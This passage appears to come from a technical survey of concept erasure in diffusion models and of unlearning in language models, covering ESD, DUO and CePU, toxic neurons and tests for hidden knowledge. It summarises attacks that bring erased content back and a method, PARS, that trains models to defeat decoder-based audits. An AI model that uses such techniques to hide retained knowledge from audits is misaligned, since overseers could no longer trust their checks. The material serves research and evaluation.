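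In the example above, the original model predicts 0.2 without a caption and 0.5 for "nudity". With η = 1, ESD trains the model to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "nudity". If training hasn't changed the prediction without a caption, ordinary guidance for "nudity" now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 in the original model. Typing the word therefore moves the picture away from nudity, without a separate steering program.

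The effect depends on which weights developers train. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It suits the painter's complaint because it acts mainly when her name is in the prompt. ESD-u changes the other layers and weakens the concept under any prompt, which is useful for removing nudity but can damage related styles. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, pictures generated in other artists' styles also lost some features.

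On the I2P prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 of Stable Diffusion's pictures and 134 of ESD-u's. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit images, still produced 417 such pictures. In a test of ESD-x on five artists, 13 people saw real works by an artist and one further picture, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Unedited Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists (3.16). The score fell to 2.22 with a negative prompt, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 with ESD-x.

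ESD did less well on whole classes of objects. Averaged over ten classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of pictures after they were erased, because erasure had removed mostly details such as crosses. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity that ESD-u erased from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects from 7% to 34%.

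*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) suggests that negative guidance is a poor training target for a concept as widespread as nudity, because methods that apply it during sampling also reach a point where they reduce nudity no further. If so, developers with a better target might not need to train the layers outside cross-attention.

ESD and similar methods teach a model to treat the erased concept like some replacement, often an empty prompt, and the choice of replacement also affects what else the model loses. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared replacements using 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, mostly harmed the model's pictures of other dogs, but also those of oboes and bell cotes, which the model already drew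 badly. Using a synonym as the replacement left the concept largely intact, and using an unrelated concept did as much damage to other concepts as using an empty prompt. A close relative, such as the Clumber spaniel, did the least damage, so Bui and colleagues search for such a replacement automatically. In the painter's case, this would probably attach her name to the style of a similar painter, who might also object.

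Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, in which the model predicts a velocity (the direction in which the picture should change) rather than the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of ESD that applies negative guidance to velocities, and another method that works on velocities without training. *FlowErase-RL* treats erasure as a reward to maximise, as the methods in the previous section do for text.

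### Guidance without training in 2026

Gandikota and colleagues changed the weights partly because users can switch off guidance. This matters less for a company that runs the generator itself, and guidance has improved a great deal since 2023. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, EBSG, that determines when to steer, where in the picture, and towards what.

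The company would first prepare a pack of examples, grouped into families such as naked bodies and sexual acts. Each example has keywords for the unwanted content, optionally a picture, and a safe alternative such as "clothed person". At each step, EBSG compares the direction in which the user's caption is moving the picture with the direction of the unwanted concept. If the two are similar enough, steering begins and stays on. The model's attention layers show which regions match which family, and EBSG assigns each region to the best match. It then adjusts the guided prediction:

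$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\odot\big(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

M_f marks the regions that belong to family f, and s is the strength. The two d terms are the changes that the safe and the harmful keywords each make to the prediction without a caption. The edit turns a naked figure into a clothed one and should leave the landscape behind it much the same.

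Kil and colleagues tested EBSG with four collections of prompts designed to provoke nudity or get past safeguards. A vision-language model sorted the pictures into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant to the prompt. Its labels matched those of human judges on 82.6% of pictures from a wider range of harmful subjects. The table gives the percentage of pictures that were safe or only partly unsafe.

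| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4DN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 64.1 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 87.3 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 67.5 |
| ESD | 85.9 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 64.9 |
| EBSG | 97.2 | 96.2 | 84.2 | 97.4 |

A test that only detects nudity can wrongly count irrelevant pictures as successes. RECE, a method that edits weights directly, produced no fully unsafe pictures for the Ring-A-Bell prompts, but 45.6% of its pictures were classed as irrelevant, for instance because they no longer showed a recognisable person.

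Other subjects are harder to suppress than nudity. On selected I2P prompts about illegal activity, only 46.7% of EBSG's pictures passed, though the other methods tested did worse. Kil and colleagues got almost the same average over seven harmful subjects whether they suppressed one at a time (73.6%) or all seven together (73.1%). But someone has to build and calibrate a pack for each new subject.

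### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference-tuning offers another way to change the weights. DPO needs the probability of a finished output, which a language model provides by multiplying token probabilities. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through countless sequences of noisy intermediate pictures, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is impractical. Diffusion-DPO, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents as the extension of DPO to images, avoids the sum. According to *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), it defines the objective over the whole path from noise to picture, which allows training to adjust each denoising step. In practice the loss compares errors in predicting noise:

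$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x_t^+,c)-\Delta_\theta(x_t^-,c)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta_\theta(x_t,c)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|_2^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c)\|_2^2$$

The plus sign marks the preferred picture and the minus sign the rejected one. Δ is negative if the model removes noise from a picture better than the reference model, and positive if it does worse. At the start, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.693. If β = 100 and the error then falls by 0.01 on the preferred picture and rises by 0.03 on the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.018.

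Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) applied this loss to unlearning in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. They wanted to train on pictures because a method that works through prompts has to deal with every synonym of "nudity" and every indirect expression for it. But a picture contains more than the unwanted content, so a model that unlearns a picture of a naked woman in a forest may also get worse at drawing women and forests.

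The method, DUO, therefore pairs each unsafe picture with an edited version of itself. SDEdit adds moderate noise to the picture, enough to blur the details but not the layout. The model then removes the noise while guidance steers it away from "naked" and, where possible, towards "dressed". The result shows nearly the same woman in nearly the same forest, with clothes on. Changing the word in the prompt and generating a new picture would often have changed the background too.

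The pairing protects the forest because the loss depends only on the difference between the two errors. If a change to the weights makes the model worse at forests, both errors rise by about the same amount and the loss hardly changes, so training doesn't favor that change. To lower the loss, training has to change how the model handles what differs between the two pictures, which is mostly the nudity.

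However, because of the same cancellation, the loss doesn't stop the model from accidentally getting worse at forests. In the example above, the errors could rise by 0.02 and 0.06 instead, and the loss would still be 0.018. Park and colleagues found that the DPO loss alone didn't preserve the model's other abilities well enough, so they added a term that keeps the model's prediction for pure noise close to the original. Without this term, and with a small β, the model produced unrecognisable pictures from ordinary captions. They apply the term only to pure noise so that it doesn't preserve the unsafe details that training should remove.

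With suitable values of β, DUO prevented nudity in nearly 90% of cases under each of three attacks (Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and Concept Inversion). It barely degraded ordinary pictures. With β = 250, FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 13.52 to 13.59. Violence was harder to remove, and Park and colleagues had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train a small adapter for each and merge them. Even then, the attacks succeeded more often than they did for nudity, and FID rose to 18.28 with β = 500.

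Park and colleagues describe DUO as removing the visual features themselves, but the attack results only partly support this. Under Concept Inversion, which uses the model's weights, DUO often produced completely corrupted pictures. These count as successful defences, even though a model without knowledge of nudity would not produce anything like them. DUO also needs the unwanted concept to have a natural safe counterpart. Nudity has one, and for the painter the company could use the same scene in another style.

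### Models that draw in a few steps

Many companies now use distilled generators, which learn from a slower model to generate images in two to eight steps. Distillation can also help with removal, but here its only purpose is to save time. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that preference losses such as DUO's work much less well on distilled generators.

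The Diffusion-DPO loss uses the error in the predicted noise as a substitute for the error in the finished picture. For an ordinary diffusion model, this is justified. Subtracting the predicted noise from x_t and rescaling gives f_θ(x_t), the model's estimate of the clean picture, and the two errors are proportional:

$$\|x_0-f_\theta(x_t)\|_2^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|_2^2$$

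With α_t = 0.1, for example, the picture error is always nine times the noise error. But latent consistency models, a common kind of distilled model, calculate the clean picture as a weighted sum of this estimate and the noisy input. The two errors are therefore no longer proportional, and lowering the noise error may barely improve the picture the user sees.

Using the picture error directly doesn't solve the problem. A consistency model can draw in a few steps because it gives nearly the same estimate of the clean picture from every noise level, and training on the picture error does nothing to preserve this agreement. Patel and colleagues therefore propose CePU, which measures the agreement itself. It adds the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring levels, t_j and t_{j−1}, and compares the two estimates:

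$$\Delta^{C}_\theta(x_{t_j},c)=\|f_\theta(x_{t_j},c)-f_\theta(x_{t_{j-1}},c)\|_2^2-\|f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_j},c)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_{t_{j-1}},c)\|_2^2$$

This consistency error replaces Δ in the Diffusion-DPO loss. Under the unsafe prompt, training makes the estimates agree more for the safe picture and less for the unsafe one. The model should then be less able to converge on the unsafe picture in the few steps it has. A second term keeps its estimates for safe prompts close to the original model's. The derivation isn't exact, because CePU leaves out the interactions between distant steps, which would take a lot of computation. Patel and colleagues call their reward a heuristic and rely on experiments to justify it.

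The table shows some of their results. The first two columns give the share of pictures in which a detector recognised Angelina Jolie, or the other celebrities it should recognise, after her likeness was removed from the consistency model DreamShaper-V8-LCM. The last column counts exposed body parts in pictures from SD-Turbo, a model distilled in a different way. SafetyDPO is another preference method, and FADE trains the model without preferences.

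| Method | Jolie recognised | Others recognised | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 60.9% | 68.0% | 876 |
| ESD-u | 0% | 2.3% | 33 |
| FADE | 0% | 23.1% | 147 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0% | 8.6% | 60 |
| DUO | 0% | 26.2% | 98 |
| SafetyDPO | 0% | 32.8% | 16 |
| CePU | 0% | 55.1% | 6 |

The older preference losses suppressed the targets here but did far more damage to other faces. They suppressed less on an earlier version of DreamShaper, where the detector still recognised Jolie in 25% of pictures after Diffusion-DPO and 28% after DUO, compared with 19% after CePU. FADE removed more nudity from DreamShaper-V8-LCM than CePU did, leaving 57 detections compared with 130, but it changed harmless pictures about five times as much.

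CePU takes about 15 minutes on a single A5000 GPU. The alternative is to remove the concept from the slow model and distil it again. Patel and colleagues cite one distillation run that took 32 GPU hours and another that took 36 hours on 72 GPUs.

An object such as a garbage truck has no obvious safe counterpart to use as the preferred picture. For objects, CePU therefore drops the preferred picture from the loss, as NPO does for text, and keeps the term that preserves the model's output for other prompts. Over ten classes of objects, recognition of the erased class fell from 64.1% to zero, while recognition of the others fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%.

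### Avoidance or removal

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Two of them, Gandikota and Bau, later helped test that claim in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept by any route.

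They tested seven methods on ten kinds of objects and three artistic styles, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods included ESD, gradient ascent and STEREO, which searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them. In one test, the original model draws the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finishes the picture. In another, the program adds extra noise after each step to explore more possible pictures, and keeps the best result of several runs. Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk are attacks that search for an input that makes the edited model produce the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. In the last row, a higher figure is better.

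| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Textual Inversion | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.0 | 16.6 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Extra noise | 30.7 | 27.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Finishing after 10 steps | 54.8 | 36.9 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated concepts | 71.3 | 70.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

All four methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. But ESD-x still completed the concept in 54.8% of the half-drawn pictures, compared with 78.0% for the original model. This fits the method, which changes the layers that connect the prompt to the picture. Once a picture contains the outline of a church, the model can finish it without the word. The model might therefore stop responding to the painter's name but still be able to finish a sketch in her style.

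Gradient ascent completed only 3.2% of these pictures, but it also did worse on unrelated concepts, where the classifier recognised 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 71.3% for ESD-x. Some of its resistance may reflect this damage, since a model that draws everything less well will also finish fewer churches. A model retrained without churches would help separate the damage from the removal of the concept. It would also show how often a model trained without churches can complete one from a good start, which the 54.8% doesn't separate from retained knowledge.

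The pictures that the models generated in place of the erased concept support the same conclusion. As erasure grew stronger, the pictures from gradient ascent moved towards one particular neighbouring concept, as if the prompt still led the model to the right area but the model could no longer produce the original. ESD produced a variety of pictures, much like those the model generates without any prompt. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues take this as further evidence that ESD redirects the prompt. They warn that the division isn't clean. STEREO, for example, resisted the input searches and the extra noise, yet completed about a fifth of the half-drawn pictures.

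The study did not test any preference-based method, so the company can't learn from it whether DUO or CePU removes a concept or only avoids it. Judging only from its design, DUO might do better than ESD-x on the completion test, because it trains on partly noised unsafe pictures, which resemble the test's half-drawn ones, and leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. DUO's resistance to hostile prompts doesn't settle the question, since STEREO also resisted them.

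## Looking inside a preference-tuned model

Prompts and attacks test a model from outside. Researchers can also compare its weights and internal computations before and after preference-tuning. The most detailed comparisons concern toxic language. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced how DPO made GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, less toxic.

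### Finding the toxic vectors

For each token, GPT-2 medium computes a hidden state x, a list of 1,024 numbers that its 24 layers update in turn. Neurons do much of the updating, with 4,096 of them in each layer. Neuron i has a key vector k_i, which determines how strongly it activates, and a value vector v_i, which it adds to the hidden state in proportion to its activation m_i:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(x\cdot k_i)$$

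The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero. Each value vector makes some words more probable and others less, so researchers can list the words it promotes most.

To find the vectors that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state. They used 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. The top words for these vectors are mostly insults, swear words and sexual terms.

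A probe shows only that a direction correlates with a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that steering can test whether the direction also causes the behaviour. Lee and colleagues did this by subtracting a toxic vector from the hidden state during generation.

They also used steering to make the training data for DPO. For each of 24,576 Wikipedia sentences, the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text was a continuation they had steered towards toxicity with PPLM, the method described earlier. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs.

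The table compares the two approaches. Toxicity is the average Perspective API score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. Lee and colleagues set the steering strength so that perplexity was close to DPO's.

| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract the main direction of the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
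| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |

Subtracting a single fixed vector thus achieved between 60% and 85% of DPO's reduction. There is a mathematical reason for the similarity. As *MetaSteer* (2026) explains, a model's preference between two possible next words depends on its final hidden state h(x) through one fixed direction:

$$\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)=h(x)\cdot(e_{y^+}-e_{y^-})$$

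Here e_y is the output vector for word y. DPO can widen the gap by moving the hidden state along this direction, much as steering does. For longer texts, the equation holds exactly only at the point where the two texts first differ. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that one training step on a simplified preference loss is equivalent to steering with strength equal to the learning rate. The similarity may extend beyond toxicity. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites a method that computes steering vectors from preference pairs without training and matches or beats DPO on mathematics and code.

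### How small shifts add up

Lee and colleagues compared the model's weights before and after DPO and found that every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction). The toxic value vectors were still there, but they activated less.

DPO had shifted the hidden state away from the region that activates the toxic neurons. The shift came from many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive, which in GPT-2 means that their activations are slightly below zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a toxic neuron's key vector k has length 1 and its dot product with the hidden state x is 0.5, which gives an activation of about 0.35. In earlier layers, 10,000 inactive neurons have activations of −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.001 in the direction of k. Each value vector is multiplied by its neuron's activation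 of −0.1, so each change lowers x·k by 0.0001. Together the changes lower it by 1, to −0.5, and the toxic neuron's activation falls to about −0.15.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why DPO makes only small changes, spread across the model. They could also undo the training's effect on toxicity by multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by 10. This raised toxicity to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and left perplexity almost unchanged.

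This is good evidence that the seven vectors still work, because the researchers added no toxic text or activations from the original model. But they don't report what the same change does to the original GPT-2. The change may have produced the toxicity by making the seven neurons much stronger than before, rather than by restoring the original process.

### More than a few neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, took part. They ran each original model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their average values in the DPO-trained version, a technique called activation patching. If toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, patching them should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned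 with a toxicity probe achieved 23.9% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

The rest came from small changes throughout the network. Some value vectors point towards toxicity and others away from it, and either kind can have a positive or a negative activation. A neuron that points away from toxicity but has a negative activation pushes the model towards toxicity, so moving its activation closer to zero reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues patched the four groups formed by these combinations one after another, in the order of the table. The percentages, calculated from their toxicity scores, show the share of DPO's total reduction that each group added.

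| Neurons patched | GPT-2 355M | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Away from toxicity, negative activation | 57% | 55% | 62% | 9% |
| Towards toxicity, negative activation | 7% | 12% | 22% | 29% |
| Away from toxicity, positive activation | 16% | 19% | 32% | 44% |
| All four groups | 121% | 94% | 117% | 85% |

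Lee and colleagues considered only neurons in the first group, which matters much less in the larger models. The total can exceed 100% because DPO also moved between 42% and 48% of all neurons towards toxicity, and the patches exclude those neurons. The shares would probably change with the order of patching, and the effects aren't simply additive. In Mistral, the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons had more effect than the roughly 70,000 neurons in the first group.

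Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested their explanation by imitating DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, up or down according to the group. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, although the generated text matched real Wikipedia passages slightly less well. They conclude that DPO leaves harmful capabilities "merely thinly masked" and that small disturbances anywhere in the network might bring them back.

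### Neurons that block an answer

The woman's complaint concerns facts, which a model may store differently from a tendency to swear. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used DPO and gradient ascent with a retain loss to make two 7-billion-parameter models forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model and measured how closely its outputs returned, with 1 meaning full recovery. Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001. Restoring the activations of neurons in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring attention as well raised the peak above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that the knowledge stays in the value vectors and that training changes only how the model retrieves it.

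However, the restored activations come from the original model, which may already have worked out the answer by those layers. A chatbot retrained without the woman's pages would still have value vectors that promote the word "hospital", so it might also name her employer if given the right activations from the old chatbot. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearned models stop focusing on key words in the question, but this also doesn't establish whether the knowledge is gone.

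Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, avoid this problem by measuring each model's neurons separately. A neuron's influence on answer y is its value h_i times the effect of a small change in that value on the answer's probability:

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial p(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Suppose one neuron has an influence of +0.4 on the name of the woman's employer. Unlearning could reduce this to +0.1, which would count as erasing. It could also leave the +0.4 in place and give another neuron an influence of −0.3. The total is +0.1 either way, but in the second case the other neuron only blocks the answer. Yang, Kim and colleagues call these blocking neurons "spurious unlearning neurons".

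They looked for these neurons in Llama 3.2 3B after it had unlearned 5% of FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities. They tried several unlearning methods, including NPO and DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer. In most of the resulting models, negative influence grew much more than positive influence shrank. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, most of the blocking appeared in the parts of attention that determine which tokens the model connects.

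If blocking neurons are hiding the answers, further training might disrupt those neurons and bring the answers back. Yang, Kim and colleagues retrained the models either on a tenth of the forgotten questions or on 1,000 unrelated instructions. The table shows the percentage of the remaining forgotten questions that each model then answered correctly. SSIUU is their proposed fix.

| Method | Llama, forgotten questions | Llama, unrelated text | Qwen 2.5 3B, forgotten questions | Qwen 2.5 3B, unrelated text |
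|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 15.3 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

All the models start at zero because the test includes only questions they had answered wrongly. But each question has three options, so a model with no knowledge of the answers would get about a third right by guessing again. DPO's 31.6% on Llama is therefore no evidence that knowledge returned. Its 47.6% on Qwen is weak evidence, since the forget set has only about 33 questions. Gradient ascent's 68.4% is harder to explain by guessing.

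The result for DPO is clearer on TOFU. The original model's answers overlapped with the true ones by 90.4%. Unlearning with DPO reduced the overlap to 19.6%, but retraining on a tenth of the forgotten questions raised it to 87.4%. With SSIUU, the overlap after retraining was 31.8%.

SSIUU adds a penalty to the usual unlearning loss whenever a negative influence changes from one training step to the next:

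$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSIUU}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda\sum_{i:\,A_i<0}\big(A_i^{\text{previous}}-A_i^{\text{current}}\big)^2$$

The model then has to forget mainly by reducing positive influence. Yang, Kim and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one in intermediate layers. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the right answer was more probable only about 20% of the time in some later layers. A model without the knowledge should score about 50%, so this model still distinguished right answers from wrong ones. SSIUU brought the figure close to 50%.

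Positive influence can fall even when a model suppresses an answer without removing it, because the derivative of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches zero. This weakness in the influence measure also affects the repair. Yang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on this one measure.

### Answers in the hidden states

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which recovered supposedly forgotten content by training decoders on hidden states, also contains a theorem about how that content could remain in the hidden states without appearing in the answers. A model's last step turns the hidden state into one logit per word. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the word probabilities, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the hidden state in some direction changes all logits by the same amount, within a small ε, information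 stored along that direction barely affects the output.

Let S be the sensitive content, R the hidden state, C the prompt together with the text so far, and Z the next token. Under assumptions about the noise in the hidden state, the theorem limits the mutual information I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

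μ_S is the average position along the direction for content S, and τ² is the variance of the noise. N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. With a variance of 4, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 0.80 units of information (nats) about the content and the output at most 0.0004.

However, the first limit includes information that the prompt already supplies, while the second leaves it out. Each question has a particular answer, so a hidden state that only identifies the question counts as carrying information about the answer under the first limit, even if the model never learned the answer. The theorem shows that silence is weak evidence of forgetting, but it doesn't show that a silent model has the knowledge.

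The experiments offer more direct evidence. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a decoder on one of its last few layers produced the correct year, 2005.

The study also trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten MUSE news articles. In the table, "wording" measures how closely a model's continuations match the articles' text, and "facts" measures how much of the right answers it gives. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist such training, and PARS is the study's own method.

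| Method | Wording before | Wording after 75 steps | Facts before | Facts after 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

After the 75 steps, the SimNPO model reproduced the wording better than the original model had before any unlearning. The retraining must have taught it something, so the scores after retraining don't measure only what the models had retained. The study gives no figures for a model retrained without the articles, which would help separate what the models had retained from what the retraining taught them.

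PARS trains decoders on four layers to recover the forgotten text, and trains the model to make even the best decoders fail:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{decoders}}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here φ* stands for the best decoders for the current model. PARS added about two hours of training. After the 75 steps, its wording score was 35% lower than SAM's (the paper's text gives 61%, which doesn't match its table). On TOFU, PARS leaked exactly as much as NPO after retraining.

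PARS may also leave a trace of its own. One test estimates whether a model was trained on a text, with lower scores suggesting it was not. On TOFU, PARS scored −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. A model that had never been trained on the text would probably not assign it such a low probability.

### Do remaining vectors mean remaining knowledge?

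Small weight changes don't show that knowledge has survived. In GPT-2, such changes were enough to cut toxicity by more than half, so they might also be enough to break the link between the woman's name and her employer. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 allows a perpendicular change of about 14% of a vector's length.

Surviving vectors are easy to find in the case of toxicity. A vector that promotes swear words is part of a vocabulary that the company wants its chatbot to keep. The fact about the woman's employer, by contrast, is a link between a name and a firm. The vectors for the name and the firm could survive after the link is gone, as they would in a retrained chatbot.

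Results from small models may not carry over to large ones either. The first group of neurons accounted for 41% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, and none of these experiments used a larger model. Yang, Sondej and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons for other behaviours with two clear sides, such as biased and unbiased text, but they didn't test any.

A probe can address the woman's case more directly, but it may learn the answers itself. In the study of hidden states, each decoder for Llama 2 7B has about 131 million adjustable numbers. On TOFU, a decoder could have learned about the authors in its test questions from its training questions. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models acquire their output layer, lists useful controls, such as running the same probe on an untrained network or with shuffled labels. For unlearning, the best control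 would be a model retrained without the woman's pages. If a decoder recovered her employer from the unlearned chatbot but not from the retrained one, the unlearned chatbot would very likely still contain the link.

A probe that fails to find knowledge is weaker evidence than one that finds it. RMU, which scrambles hidden states, had seemed to work when researchers used linear probes to look for dangerous biological knowledge, but the decoders recovered much more of it than the probes did. A probe's failure is even less informative if the model was trained against that probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) warns that reading knowledge from hidden states works as an audit only if the model was not trained to evade it, and PARS trains models against decoders of this kind.

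The company may not need to look inside the model to find hidden knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It always answered yes, although only half did. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" scored 0.887, and shifting the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the logits. These models had not undergone unlearning, but the comparison is easy to repeat. The company could first check whether its chatbot gives the woman's real employer a higher probability than similar firms, and use a probe only if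 the probabilities reveal nothing.

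## Testing whether the content can be relearned

A relearning test checks whether the chatbot has lost the name of the woman's employer or still holds it behind a learned refusal. A little training on other facts may bring the name back if the chatbot still holds it, but if the name is gone, that training should help no more than it would help a model that never learned the name.

### Running the test

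One person's facts are too few for this test, and they may give each other away, since an address can hint at an employer. Suppose the company has made its chatbot unlearn the employers of 500 people. It could then proceed as follows:

1. Write a question about each person's employer, with four possible answers.
2. Set aside 100 people at random as the test group.
3. Train the chatbot on the questions and correct answers for the other 400, and ask about the test group after every few steps.
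4. Repeat the training with a control, a model that never had any of the 500 facts.

The table shows invented results, as percentages of correct answers about the test group. Each has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The last column shows another possible result for the control.

| Training steps | Unlearned chatbot | Control | Control, other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
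| 10 | 51 | 30 | 47 |
| 25 | 68 | 33 | 63 |
| 50 | 74 | 35 | 71 |
| 100 | 75 | 35 | 73 |

With the first control, the chatbot almost certainly kept many of the facts, because the same training taught the control very little. With the second, the chatbot's recovery isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. Perhaps most of the 500 people work for the largest employer in their town, and both models learned to pick it. The chatbot's curve is the same in both cases, so the company can't interpret it without a control.

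Testers usually try several training settings and keep the best result, because training that is too weak could miss hidden knowledge. They have to do the same for the control, since picking the best of many noisy results raises any model's score.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers unlearn particular pictures, which reduced accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Further training on only the retained pictures raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so the unlearned classifiers must have kept some information about those pictures.

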